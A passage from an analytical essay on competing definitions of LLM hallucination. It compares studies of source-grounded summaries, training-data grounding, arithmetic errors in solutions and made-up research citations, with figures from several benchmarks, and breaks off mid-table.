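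Their own case study shows the weakness of this condition. They collected 64 questions about election procedures and medical diagnoses. A political consultant and a physician wrote reference answers, and software scored both these and GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers. The physician scored 0 for references to evidence, while the model scored 1.78. His overall hallucination score was also considerably worse than the model's. He explained that doctors don't cite sources to their patients, and he answered only "med school" when the researchers pressed him to name one.

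Norman and colleagues reasonably blame the scores, which involved no expert judgment. But their definition has a similar problem. If a model gave one of the physician's unhedged answers word for word, the definition would count it as unverified because it cites no source.

The rules also differ on hedging. Norman and colleagues exempt suitably hedged statements, which would presumably include "This might be a beach in Thailand". Mickus and colleagues tell annotators to leave the hedge unmarked but check the claim behind it, so "Thailand" still counts as a hallucination.

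When a checker looks beyond a fixed document, the result can depend on the date of the check. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, used resources such as Wikipedia and Google to check details that appeared in a summary but not in the source article. If they found nothing to prove or disprove a detail, they labeled it non-factual. A web page published the next day could reverse that label even though the summary hadn't changed. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) uses separate labels for "Incorrect Fact" and "Not Checkable", so a claim isn't labeled false just because no evidence was found.

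### True additions

The main problem with requiring support is that true statements can count as hallucinations. Maynez and colleagues had annotators compare 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries written by four computer programs and by the BBC's own journalists. They counted a summary as hallucinated if all three annotators marked at least one of the same words as unsupported by the article. By that measure, 76.9% of the journalists' summaries contained hallucinations, compared with 73.1% for the best program.

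As far as anyone knows, the journalists hadn't invented anything. Each of their "summaries" was the article's introductory sentence, which often contained facts missing from the rest of the text. Maynez and colleagues presumed that these sentences were factual and left them out of the next stage, in which annotators checked whether the programs' unsupported summaries were true.

In that stage, over 90% of the programs' extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, which suggests that missing support in the source is a good warning sign of falsehood. However, the annotators judged each summary as a whole, so one false detail made a summary erroneous no matter how many true details it added. For example, the summary that correctly dated the London mayoral election to 2016 also named a nonexistent Conservative MP, Zac Goldwin, so it did not count as factual.

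Cao and colleagues got a very different result when they judged each name, date, number and similar detail separately. They extracted 2,838 details from 800 BBC article summaries generated by another program, BART. The articles supported 1,921 of these details, and 55 misrepresented something in the article. The remaining 862 were extrinsic hallucinations, of which 441 were true. The other 421 included details that the researchers could neither confirm nor refute, so the true share was at least 51%. In one case, the article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and the summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The added detail is correct and useful to readers who don't know who Juncker is.

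The two studies used different programs, so the unit of judgment doesn't fully explain the difference between their results. But the second study is better evidence about individual claims, and it shows that an unsupported detail can be about as likely to be true as false.

Cao and colleagues also tested how well a computer can detect each property. Checking whether a detail's words appeared in the article was 93% accurate at telling supported details from unsupported ones, but only 81% accurate at telling true from false. They then built a classifier that also used the probability of the detail appearing in the summary, calculated with and without access to the article. They reasoned that access to the article should do little to raise the probability of a false detail. The classifier was no better at detecting missing support, but it was 91% accurate at telling true from false. When they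 used it to penalize only the details it classed as false, a summarization program became more factual without resorting to copying the article's wording.

For some tasks it is still right to reject true additions. A summary of a witness statement should contain only what the witness said, and adding a correct fact from elsewhere would misrepresent the evidence. The source-only test defines error well for that task. It works less well as a general definition of hallucination, because most people who complain that a chatbot hallucinates are not objecting to true additions, such as a correct identification of Mr Juncker.

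### Grounding in the training data

Bang and colleagues redefine an extrinsic hallucination as output that is not consistent with the model's training data, which serves as the source when the user provides none. Under this definition, a statement supported by any part of that data isn't a hallucination, even if it is controversial or wrong.

This paper and the earlier survey share three authors, including Bang and Ji, yet the two definitions can classify the same output differently. Language models sometimes reproduce private email addresses or phone numbers from their training text. Ji and colleagues report that this counts as a form of hallucination, because the information isn't in the source the user provided. The newer definition excludes it because the information is in the training data.

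The newer definition is attractive because nobody has to decide what is true about the world to apply it. Bang and colleagues argue that factuality requires an outside authority, which can be hard to define and even controversial, whereas the standard for hallucination can be internal to the model. They accept that this definition excludes many falsehoods. They classify TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, as a test of factuality rather than hallucination, because models often learn those misconceptions from their training text.

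The internal standard is impractical to apply, because support for a claim "could be anywhere in the training data". HalluLens, the benchmark that Bang and colleagues built on their definition, therefore uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data, assuming that most advanced models were trained on it. In one test, an LLM generates 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. Another LLM grades the answers as correct, incorrect or unverifiable, and counts incorrect and unverifiable answers as hallucinations. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o declined 4% of the questions, and 45% of the answers it gave were hallucinations. Llama-3.1-405B declined 57% and hallucinated in 27% of the answers it gave.

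A different test uses questions about things that don't exist, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. A model should abstain, and any description of the shop counts as a hallucination. Mistral-7B failed to abstain in 86% of these cases on average, and Llama-3.1-405B in 7%.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) defends the use of Wikipedia by arguing that it turns an implicit assumption about the training data into "a documented approximation". That is an improvement, but the approximation changes what the benchmark measures. If a model repeats a wrong date from another website in its training data, the definition does not count this as a hallucination, but the test does, because the date differs from Wikipedia's. For short questions, HalluLens therefore comes close to measuring factuality with Wikipedia as the authority. The researchers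 also searched the web, rather than any model's training data, to confirm that names such as Storyhouse were invented.

New discoveries raise a problem that better access to the training data wouldn't solve. Bang and colleagues include unsolved scientific problems among the questions on which a model should ideally abstain, because its answer may have no support in its training data. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. The training data could not have contained the result, because nobody had found it yet. If grounding means support from some existing passage, the disproof was an extrinsic hallucination and the model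 should have abstained.

A looser reading of "consistent with the training data", in which an output only has to avoid contradicting the data, might avoid this verdict, but it would also let a description of Storyhouse pass. Bang and colleagues count that description as a hallucination precisely because the shop is absent from the data.

Perhaps, instead, an output has to follow logically from the data to avoid being a hallucination, as a valid proof follows from established mathematics. Van Deemter points out that all the data that shape a model's answer, taken together, tend to contradict themselves. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so no output would be a hallucination. Some logics tolerate contradictions, but he warns that using one would considerably complicate the idea of an output following from its input.

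Bang and colleagues set fiction aside as a case where invention can be welcome. They could also exempt attempts at discovery, but a user who asks a model to settle a conjecture wants a correct proof, whereas a user who asks for a story doesn't expect its events to be true. The model may produce a correct proof or an equally convincing but invalid one. Neither appears in the training data, so a checker must work out whether a proof is correct to tell a discovery from a hallucination.

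## Definition by example: wrong steps in arithmetic

Arithmetic provides some of the clearest cases for a definition by example. A reader can tell that "the sum of 45 and 15 is 70" is wrong without searching the web or reading a source document, but researchers still disagree about whether this error is a hallucination.

### Clear cases, but no rule for the next one

Examples help most when people have to label a lot of output. Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, trained programs to detect wrong steps in LLMs' solutions to mathematics problems. They listed six types of hallucination, with a one-sentence description and an example of each. The example of a calculation error is a model working out the perimeter of a 4-by-3 rectangle as 2 × (4 + 3) = 16, when the answer is 14. Five specialists used the list to label ChatGPT's solutions step by step. Their agreement was good for a choice among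 six types, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Readers of a definition by example have to work out what the examples have in common, which is difficult. Li and colleagues describe hallucinations in general as "incorrect or unverifiable statements", but one of their examples is a correct and verifiable answer. A user asks for 25 divided by 100 as a fraction, and the model answers 0.25. They include it because it ignores the instruction. A reader who had only the examples could not tell whether a correct answer twice as long as the user wanted should count too.

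Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026) met this problem on a large scale in *HalluScope*. They trained models to find and label errors in answers to questions about images, using a list of 12 error types from an earlier benchmark called MHALO. An LLM labeled the training data, but it used some labels that weren't on the list. They wrote over 80 rules to convert its labels. Some rules only corrected spelling or capitals, but others required judgment, such as changing "Factual_Error" to "Knowledge_Error". If a label still matched nothing on the list, they discarded the sample. Every error in the finished dataset therefore has one of the 12 labels, but this doesn't show that 12 types are enough.

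The two lists also divide errors on different principles. Li and colleagues divide them by what a checker needs to find them. Intrinsic errors, such as a step that contradicts the previous one, can be found using only the question and the model's own text. Extrinsic errors (calculation errors, factual errors and fabrications) require something beyond these. MHALO instead separates errors of perception, such as getting a car's color wrong, from errors of reasoning. Contradicting a previous step and adding wrongly are therefore different kinds of error for Li and colleagues, but both are reasoning errors in MHALO. Other lists differ in which errors they include. ROSCOE, an earlier set of measures for reasoning errors, includes bad grammar and repetition, which Li and colleagues leave out.

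### One wrong sum in four schemes

Li and colleagues needed thousands of solutions with labeled errors, so they had an LLM, Llama-3-70B, insert errors into correct solutions. Their instructions for inserting a calculation error include the example "the sum of 45 and 15 is 70", which no model had given as an answer.

Two later papers list hallucination as one of several types of error. Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J. (2026), in *LinAlg-Bench*, examined how models fail at problems about matrices, which are grids of numbers. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, planted errors in worked solutions to find out how much they harm a model trained on them. The table applies each list's definitions to the wrong sum.

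| Scheme | Purpose | Types | Label for the wrong sum | Is it a hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Detect wrong steps in solutions | 6 types of hallucination | Calculation error | Yes |
| MHALO, as used by Jin and colleagues | Find, label and explain errors in answers about images | 12 types of hallucination | Calculation error | Yes |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Explain failures on matrix problems | 10 main types of error, including hallucination | Arithmetic | No |
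| Misra and colleagues | Plant realistic errors in training data | 6 types of error, including hallucination | Calculation error | No |

The first scheme classifies the wrong sum as an extrinsic hallucination, on the grounds that a checker should verify it with outside tools such as a calculator. This fits badly with the definitions of Ji and colleagues, on which the scheme builds. A calculator adds no facts to the problem, so the error should be intrinsic under those definitions, because the numbers given, 45 and 15, already rule out a total of 70.

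It is also unclear which errors belong to this type. The instructions for planting calculation errors suggest using the formula for a circle's circumference when the question asks for its area, but Agarwal and colleagues have a separate label for wrong methods like this. Llama-3-70B, asked to add a calculation error to the solution of an equation with 7 on one side, proposed subtracting 3 from both sides and wrote "7 - 9 = -2". Li and colleagues counted this as a failed attempt at a calculation error. The subtraction is correct, but the 9 appears nowhere in the problem.

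Including calculation errors clearly helps to detect wrong steps. Li and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of the six types and used all six to choose the best of 64 candidate solutions to each problem. The chosen solution was right for 93% of problems in a set of grade-school questions and 58% in a harder set. Without the calculation detector, these figures fell to 89% and 53%, the largest drop from removing any one detector. Removing the fabrication detector lowered accuracy by two percentage points on each set. But the calculation detector would be just as useful if the errors it detects weren't called hallucinations.

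Jin and colleagues describe hallucinations as output inconsistent with "visual content, textual context, or commonsense knowledge". It isn't obvious which of these a wrong sum violates, but it counts as a hallucination because calculation errors are on their list of types. The label can also be hard to apply. Three people checked the labels on 100 samples, and any two of them agreed in 66–76% of cases. They usually agreed that the marked words were wrong but sometimes disagreed about the type, such as whether an error was a calculation error or a misjudged quantity. Suppose a picture shows a box of 45 apples and a box of 15, and the model reports 70 apples. It may have miscounted one of the boxes or added the two numbers wrongly, and we can't tell which from its answer.

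Jin and colleagues' larger model did better than every rival on 7 of the 12 types, but it was notably weak on calculation errors. Its F1 score on these, which combines the share of errors it finds with the share of its alarms that are right, was 15.8 out of 100, compared with 63.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5. A detector has to do a sum itself to notice that the answer is wrong, rather than look at the picture again as it would for a wrong color. Jin and colleagues also tested whether the labels help a model correct itself. After four rounds of feedback that only marked the errors, one model answered 77.63% of questions correctly. Adding the error types raised this by less than two points, to 79.40%, and feedback that explained the errors raised it to 81.17%.

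### Hallucination as one error among several

Agarwal and colleagues reserve the label "hallucination" for cases where a model "abandons or fabricates computation". They gave 660 problems to ten models available by early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting them run code. They labeled each of the 1,156 wrong answers by its first error. A wrong value counted as a sign error if only its sign was wrong, and as an arithmetic error if its size was wrong.

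This separation produced the paper's main finding. Sign errors fell from 33.0% of failures on 3-by-3 matrices to 17.2% on 5-by-5 matrices, while hallucinations rose from 17.0% to 47.1%. The procedures are the same for both sizes, but the larger matrices need many more steps, and the models more often stopped carrying out the computation.

Many of these cases involve plain invention. A typical one concerns eigenvalues, numbers that characterize a matrix and take a long calculation to find. In 205 answers about 5-by-5 matrices, the model set up the right equation, remarked that it was complex, and then reported results from Python, WolframAlpha or another tool that it had no access to. Some inventions were hard to detect. The eigenvalues of a matrix always add up to its trace, the sum of the numbers on its main diagonal. In a group of 20 guessed answers, the false eigenvalues also added up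 to the trace 45% of the time.

Computing the trace is the benchmark task closest to adding 45 and 15. Agarwal and colleagues mark hallucination as structurally impossible for this task because it is purely additive. The models made only one mistake in 600 trace problems, so the exclusion has little practical effect. But it is a stipulation, because a model could state a trace without adding anything up.

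Misra and colleagues define hallucination differently, as one of six types of error they identified by reading 30 wrong solutions by a small model, OLMo-2-1B. The model makes a hallucination error when it "introduces a random number" and a calculation error when it "makes an arithmetic mistake". The other four types are using the wrong operation, putting a number from the problem in the wrong place, adding an unnecessary step and forgetting a necessary one. Two of the researchers then sorted 601 wrong solutions to grade-school problems, and 93.51% fit at least one type.

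One of their problems requires the step 6 × 2 = 12. They give 6 × 2 = 10.41722 as an example of a calculation error and 8 × 2 = 16 as an example of a hallucination error, where the multiplication is correct but the 8 has no source in the problem. If a problem requires adding 45 and 15, the scheme makes "45 + 15 = 70" a calculation error and "45 + 25 = 70" a hallucination, provided that 25 isn't in the problem. If it is, the model has used a number from the problem in the wrong place, which is a third type of error. The stray 9 in "7 - 9 = -2" is a hallucination by this standard, although Li and colleagues rejected it as a calculation error.

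The two schemes agree about the wrong sum but define hallucination differently. In one, the model uses a random number and keeps calculating, while in the other it gives up on the calculation and reports an imaginary Python result, which goes further than introducing a random number.

When Misra and colleagues trained the model on corrupted solutions, hallucination errors lowered its accuracy more slowly than the other five types of error did. But all six types lowered accuracy, and a further stage of training that rewarded correct final answers reversed nearly all of the loss. The difference is weak evidence that invented numbers are a special kind of error.

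### The case for counting a miscalculation

The simplest broad definition counts the wrong sum as a hallucination because it is a plausible falsehood. Liu and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models with Self-Consistency-Based Hallucination Detection*, use such a definition, with 7 × 8 = 54 as an example. A model writes such a line as fluently and confidently as a correct one. The errors are also often small. Misra and colleagues fitted a curve to OLMo-2-1B's calculation errors to make their planted errors realistic, and the curve implies that about half of the model's errors missed the right result by less than 4%. Someone skimming a solution could easily overlook an error of that size.

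A wrong step can also make later ones wrong. Liu and Fang point out that a single hallucinated statement can invalidate a whole derivation even if every other step is correct. Agarwal and colleagues told five models to use Gaussian elimination on 5-by-5 matrices. The method needs relatively few operations, but each step uses fractions from the one before. The models typically got the first two steps right, then made an error at the third or fourth that carried through the rest of the calculation.

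Errors don't always spread, however. Li and colleagues print a solution in which a model calculates the surface area of a box with sides of 5, 7 and 11. It works out 2 × 5 × 7 as 74 instead of 70 and reaches a total of 338. The next step is wrong as well, and then the model gives its final answer as 334, which is correct. (The detectors gave the step with the 74 a high score and objected only to the one after it.)

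Even when an error spreads to later steps, that is a poor reason to call it a hallucination. A wrong operation, a forgotten step or a misprint in the question can spoil later steps in the same way, which is a reason to catch all such errors early.

### The case against

Ji and colleagues count the wrong date in the summary about the Ebola vaccine as a hallucination, although a reader can easily check it against the input. So the fact that a reader can check a sum from the prompt alone is not enough reason to exclude wrong sums, even though checking an invented fact means looking elsewhere.

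Another objection to calling a wrong arithmetic step a hallucination is that the model invents nothing. It applies the right operation to two numbers the user supplied and gets the wrong result. This is a better objection, because it explains why a made-up Python result seems different in kind from a slip in addition. Detection results also suggest a difference. When Li and colleagues had Claude 3 look for planted errors, it found 99% of the fabrications but only about a third of the calculation errors. Some of the fabrications were easy to spot, though, such as a "Chrono Vector" discovered by a Dr. Sophia Patel.

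But the line between miscalculating and inventing depends on how much working the model shows. If it writes "45 + 15 = 70", it appears to have added wrongly. If it writes only "the total is 70", it may have added wrongly, used a number that wasn't in the problem, or guessed. Agarwal and colleagues have their judge check, among other things, whether the model gave fewer than two meaningful steps before asserting a result. By that test, the same mistake can change from "arithmetic" to "hallucination" just because the model answered more briefly. Even written steps may not match what went on inside the model, so telling miscalculation from invention would require evidence about how it computes sums.

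The remaining objection is that the error already has a name, "miscalculation". A second name does harm only when it is broader and replaces the first. A made-up reference can be called both a fabrication and a hallucination, but if Agarwal and colleagues had called every wrong computation a hallucination, they could not have reported a rise from 17.0% to 47.1%. They don't always keep to their own distinction, though. Elsewhere they describe a wrong fraction as a "hallucinated numerator", and Misra and colleagues mention "arithmetic hallucinations" to explain why they didn't let an LLM recalculate their spoiled solutions. Both phrases refer to errors that would fall under another heading in each paper's own list.

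### What each choice commits one to

If a wrong sum is a hallucination because it is false, then wrong signs, misapplied formulas and invalid proofs are hallucinations too. The hallucination rate on a mathematics test is then nearly the same as the error rate. Wrong sums also need a different remedy from invented facts, since a calculator is more useful for them than a search for documents. Falsity alone can't justify including wrong sums while excluding some of these other errors, and the examples give no other reason.

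Someone who excludes the wrong sum can't call an output a hallucination just because it is false, and has to explain what counts as inventing something. They must also reconsider cases that other researchers treat as hallucinations, such as DeepSeek-V3's miscounting of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", where all the letters are in the prompt. Under their definition, a low hallucination rate also doesn't show that a model's answers are right. Of the 100 wrong answers on 3-by-3 matrices that Agarwal and colleagues collected, 83 were not hallucinations by Agarwal and colleagues' definition.

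## Definition by example: made-up research citations

Made-up research citations are among the easiest hallucinations to check. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) point out in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* that publishers' databases hold a correct value for every part of a reference, whereas the truth of ordinary prose is often ambiguous. A reader who doubts a citation can usually find out quickly whether the paper exists by searching for its title.

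A failed search doesn't prove that a paper is imaginary, though. For *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used software to look up the titles of 2.2 million references in papers from AI and computer security conferences. The software found no good match for 2,530 references, and sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking these by hand. They traced 1,301 to genuine academic works and 490 to websites, code and other non-academic sources. Another 136 referred to real papers but had some details wrong. The assistants couldn't trace the remaining 603.

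One of the untraceable references is to a 2018 journal article about detecting tampered computer chips. The journal's archive doesn't contain it, but Google Scholar lists it because a group of researchers keeps citing it. Xu and colleagues suspect that it is an internal or restricted document, but still count it as a "ghost citation". *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would presumably count it as real, because it accepts a title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it.

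### A formal definition

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, define a hallucinated reference as one for which no authoritative record matches all the essential fields. The fields are the title (T), authors (A), URL or other identifier (U), venue, meaning the journal or conference (V), and year (Y). Let c be 1 for a field that is consistent with the record and 0 for a field that isn't. The test is then

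S = c_T × c_A × c_U × c_V × c_Y

A reference is real only if S = 1, so one inconsistent field makes it a hallucination. This is really a broad definition, though it covers only one kind of error.

To be "consistent", a citation to an academic work must give the title word for word, but it can use initials for first names, and the year can be off by up to two years if the paper first appeared as a preprint. Missing page numbers and wrong capitals don't matter, but the list of hallucination types that accompanies the definition includes leaving out an author.

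The test that Shi and colleagues run is more lenient than the definition. An LLM makes the final decision, and its instructions require only matching titles and author lists that broadly agree. They explicitly allow a shortened author list. The instructions also omit the reference's identifier, so the LLM can't detect a false DOI (the permanent code that identifies a publication). A reference with a missing author and a false DOI can therefore pass the test, even though it is a hallucination on two counts by the definition.

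### Borderline cases

Other researchers use different rules. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, count a reference as made up if they can't find the paper, or if the closest match differs in at least two key attributes, such as the authors and the page numbers. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, require information that is verifiably fabricated, not just missing. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorts made-up references into five types, some of which include real details. The automatic checks used in *GhostCite* and by Zhao and colleagues cover only the title.

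| Is it a hallucination? | Shi and colleagues | Sakai and colleagues | Ansari | Denny and colleagues | Title-only checks (Xu and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real title, invented authors | Yes | Not if everything else is right | Yes | Yes | No |
| Real paper, link to an unrelated one | Yes | Not if everything else is right | Yes | No explicit rule | No |
| Real paper that doesn't support the claim | No | No | No | No | No |
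| Misspelled author name | Yes, by their list of types | No | No | No | No |

Denny and colleagues found an example of the first case, a reference that gives the title, conference and DOI of a real paper, "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", but credits it to three prominent researchers who didn't write it. A search for the title would seem to confirm the reference. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, scores references out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and accepts any score of 80 or more, so a reference with a real title, the right year and entirely wrong authors passes with exactly 80. In the CiteAudit benchmark, 1,500 of the 2,500 false references that Shi and colleagues made by altering real ones keep the real title, so a title-only check would miss them.

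A working link to an unrelated paper usually comes with other false details. Ansari's example is a nonexistent paper on "few-shot learning" cited with the identifier of a real preprint that has a different title and authors. A reviewer who clicks the link sees a paper and may not check further. Everyone in the table would count this reference as a hallucination, because its title is invented. They disagree only when the paper is real and only the link is wrong. Sakai and colleagues report that a wrong identifier in one database entry spread to hundreds of later citations, which looks more like copying than hundreds of separate inventions.

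None of the researchers in the table count citations of real papers that don't support the claim. Ansari lists this as a limitation. *CiteAudit* is subtitled "You Cited It, But Did You Read It?", but its test doesn't compare the cited paper with the sentence that cites it. This is a serious gap, because a reader who relies on the claim is misled whether the paper is imaginary or irrelevant. To check for support, someone has to read the paper and judge whether the claim follows from it, which raises the same difficulties that van Deemter found with restaurant descriptions. Made-up citations are an easy example partly because these researchers leave out this harder check.

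Researchers also disagree about which human slips to exclude. Ansari excludes "Smtih" for "Smith" because a reader can still identify the work. Shi and colleagues say in their introduction that hallucinated references differ from minor typographical errors, but their list of types includes changes to the spelling of names. Researchers disagree about missing authors too. Denny and colleagues found a reference that names four of a paper's six authors, and they don't count such omissions if the remaining details are correct. This rule seems better because a checker can find out whether the details are false or only incomplete. To exclude "human" slips, a checker would have to know who made them, and a tired author and an LLM could both drop two names and produce identical references.

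### Made-up references in published papers

Sakai and colleagues studied all 17,842 papers published in 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language technology, including their workshops. Software extracted about 740,000 references, selected those that mentioned these conferences or the preprint server arXiv, and compared their titles with four databases. It flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers as suspicious. The researchers checked these by hand, moving on to the next paper as soon as they confirmed that a reference was made up. They found 295 papers with at least one made-up reference, 20 from 2024 (0.28% of that year's papers) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). The true figures are probably higher, since the software ignored references to most other venues.

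Such a rise is hard to explain without LLMs, but a single false reference doesn't show that an author used an LLM. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent 2024 conference paper that is listed in Google Scholar and cited by more than one published paper. Someone could have copied the reference from there without using an LLM. Xu and colleagues found an untraceable reference in a 2022 security paper, from the period they treat as before LLMs.

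Ansari relied on a list from GPTZero, an AI detection company. Its software scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and its staff confirmed 100 made-up references in 53 papers. Ansari, working alone, classified 66 of these as total fabrications that had no overlap with any real work, and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Four had the identifier of an unrelated paper, two contained placeholders such as "Firstname Lastname", and one had a plausible but nonexistent title.

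Of the 53 papers, 49 had only one or two made-up references. Ansari takes this as a sign of minimal AI use, and the larger numbers in the other four as a sign of heavy reliance. But an author could take a whole reference list from a model and end up with only one false entry. The study also has no earlier year for comparison, so it is weaker evidence about the role of LLMs than about how easily such references get past three to five reviewers.

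Denny and colleagues could compare recent papers with earlier ones because they took 113,588 references from 5,225 computing-education papers published since 2021. They selected 464 references as possible hallucinations. Of these, 225 had the title of a real paper but doubtful authors, and 239 named a computing-education venue but had a title that an academic search service couldn't find. After repeated manual searches, the researchers confirmed only 30 as hallucinated, in 14 papers, all from 2025 or early 2026. At the field's main annual symposium, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The timing suggests that LLMs produced these references, but seven of the 30 came from a single paper, and nobody asked the papers' authors how they had written their references.

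The best evidence about authors' use of models comes from Zhao and colleagues, who estimated the total number of hallucinated references without judging each one. They searched bibliographic databases for the titles of 111 million references. They treated the share they couldn't match before LLMs became common as the ordinary error rate, and any later excess as hallucination. By this method, four large collections of papers contained about 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued. Fields whose abstracts showed more signs of LLM-assisted writing also tended to have more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44). This strongly suggests that LLMs caused much of the rise, but the method can't identify which authors used one.

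### Rates when models supply the references

When researchers ask models directly for references, they know that the models produced them. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and counted a reference as invented if they found no sufficiently similar title. Naser asked ten models for references in four subjects and used the weighted score. The table shows the developers whose models both studies tested.

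| Developer | Xu and colleagues | Naser |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 50.9% | GPT-5-mini: 11.4%; GPT-5-nano: 23.3%; GPT-4o-mini: 45.3% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 21.8% | Claude Haiku 3.5: 48.8%; Claude Haiku 4.5: 56.8% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: 45.8% | Llama 4 Maverick: 33.5%; Llama 4 Scout: 49.4% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1: 14.2% | DeepSeek-V3.1: 28.9% |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2: 41.9% | Kimi K2.5: 47.2% |

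In *GhostCite*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro invented 59.5% of its references, xAI's Grok 4 Fast 80.0% and Tencent's Hunyuan 94.9%, the highest rate. These are older models, and the figures depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was twice as high in Naser's study as in *GhostCite*, while Llama 4 Maverick's was lower. GPT-5-mini's low rate may partly reflect restraint, since it gave about half as many references as most other models did in response to the same prompts.

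Naser also asked the models questions without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that this kind of hallucination is "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic". But the result shows only that these models don't give references without being asked. It doesn't explain why a model asked for a reference makes one up instead of abstaining.

The rate depends heavily on the age of the cited work. Naser found that it was 19 percentage points higher for requests for recent work than for foundational work. In *GhostCite*, it rose from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025.

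Web search reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Rao and Callison-Burch gave three models with web search the title and authors for each of 931 real papers and asked for full references. The models got 92.7% of the details right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for little-cited ones and 65.0% for recent ones. Only 50.9% of all references were completely correct. However, about three-fifths of the errors were missing details. The models fabricated 1.8% of the details, and another 1.0% belonged to a different paper or version.

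### Types of false reference and their causes

Ansari describes the five categories in the NeurIPS study as a classification by "mechanism", meaning how a reference departs from normal practice and escapes notice. The word suggests an account of how a model produces each type, but Ansari later correctly acknowledges that the categories rest on "observable output characteristics rather than generative mechanisms".

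One of the 66 total fabrications is a reference to a nonexistent paper called "Neuralrgb-d". The same false reference appears in an early version of someone else's preprint, and Ansari suggests that a model learned it from there. A NeurIPS author might equally have copied it by hand, or a model might have invented it independently. The label "total fabrication" would be the same in each case, but the cause would matter to Bang and colleagues, who don't count errors learned from training data as hallucinations.

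Ansari also concludes from the 66% figure that LLMs tend to invent whole references instead of corrupting real ones. However, GPTZero's software looks for references that it can't verify, so it is more likely to find complete inventions. Denny and colleagues looked for real titles with the wrong authors too, and only 13 of their 30 references were complete inventions, while the other 17 had real titles. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) found many such mixtures when they asked nine models for references from memory. When asked for 15 at a time, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 40% of the titles right but only 13% of the author lists, so at least 27% of its references combined a correct title with wrong authors.

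Ansari also finds that all 100 references combine more than one type of failure. This is partly because the method gave every reference a primary and a secondary category. A typical made-up reference is completely invented and has a believable title, so it counts as both a "total fabrication" and a "semantic hallucination".

### What the example predicts about other errors

Researchers have to look inside a model to learn about causes. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Each probe learned to detect errors in one field of a reference, such as the author or the year. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, each probe scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on its own field, but close to chance, 0.46 to 0.59, on the others.

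They then identified small sets of neurons, the model's basic computing units, that were linked to errors in each citation field. Strengthening the title neurons fourfold cut the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 4.7%. Switching them off raised the share from 76.3% to 82.8% and also made authors and years somewhat more accurate, so the fields aren't entirely separate. The experiment covered one model and only computer science topics. Even if the errors have a common cause, a probe trained on names may fail on years because the model represents names and numbers differently.

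Errors in different fields of a citation tend to occur together. Rao and Callison-Burch found that when a model got the author or year wrong, it usually got the venue and DOI wrong too, as one would expect if it had confused two papers. A wrong author is therefore a good reason to distrust the rest of a reference, even if it is weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model.

Someone who understood only made-up references could predict other errors that occur when a model has to fill a familiar form with details its training text rarely repeats, such as birthdays. They would have no particular reason to expect wrong sums or the religious mistranslation of "Look around you", because neither task involves recalling a rare detail. They might also overestimate how widely the remedy for made-up references applies. Rao and Callison-Burch raised the share of completely correct references from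 50.9% to 78.3% by having the models revise them against publishers' records, but no such records exist for most sums or translations.

They could draw a more serious wrong conclusion about repetition. In Naser's study, 95.6% of the references that at least three models gave were real, as were 88.9% of those that a model repeated in response to the same prompt. Anyone who concluded from this that repeated answers are generally safe would trust the version of Llama 3 that repeatedly made the wrong choice of tetracycline for a pregnant patient.

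## How the choice of definition changes what is measured

Disputed cases, such as true statements with no source, can together change a model's reported hallucination rate, although a single case hardly affects anyone's view of the model.

### One set of answers, five rates

Suppose people ask a chatbot 100 questions about a leaflet on their town's history, and someone checks every answer against the leaflet and the town's records. The chatbot declines to answer 10 questions. It gives 58 answers that are true and supported by the leaflet, and 12 that are true but not in the leaflet, such as the first name of a mayor whom the leaflet calls only "Mayor Hobbs". The other 20 answers are false. Of these, 9 contradict the leaflet, 6 repeat the leaflet's mistakes, such as a misprinted date for the town's bridge, and 5 are about things the leaflet doesn't mention.

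| Kind of answer | Number | Contradicts the leaflet | False | Not supported by the leaflet | Not correct | False or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and supported | 58 | – | – | – | – | – |
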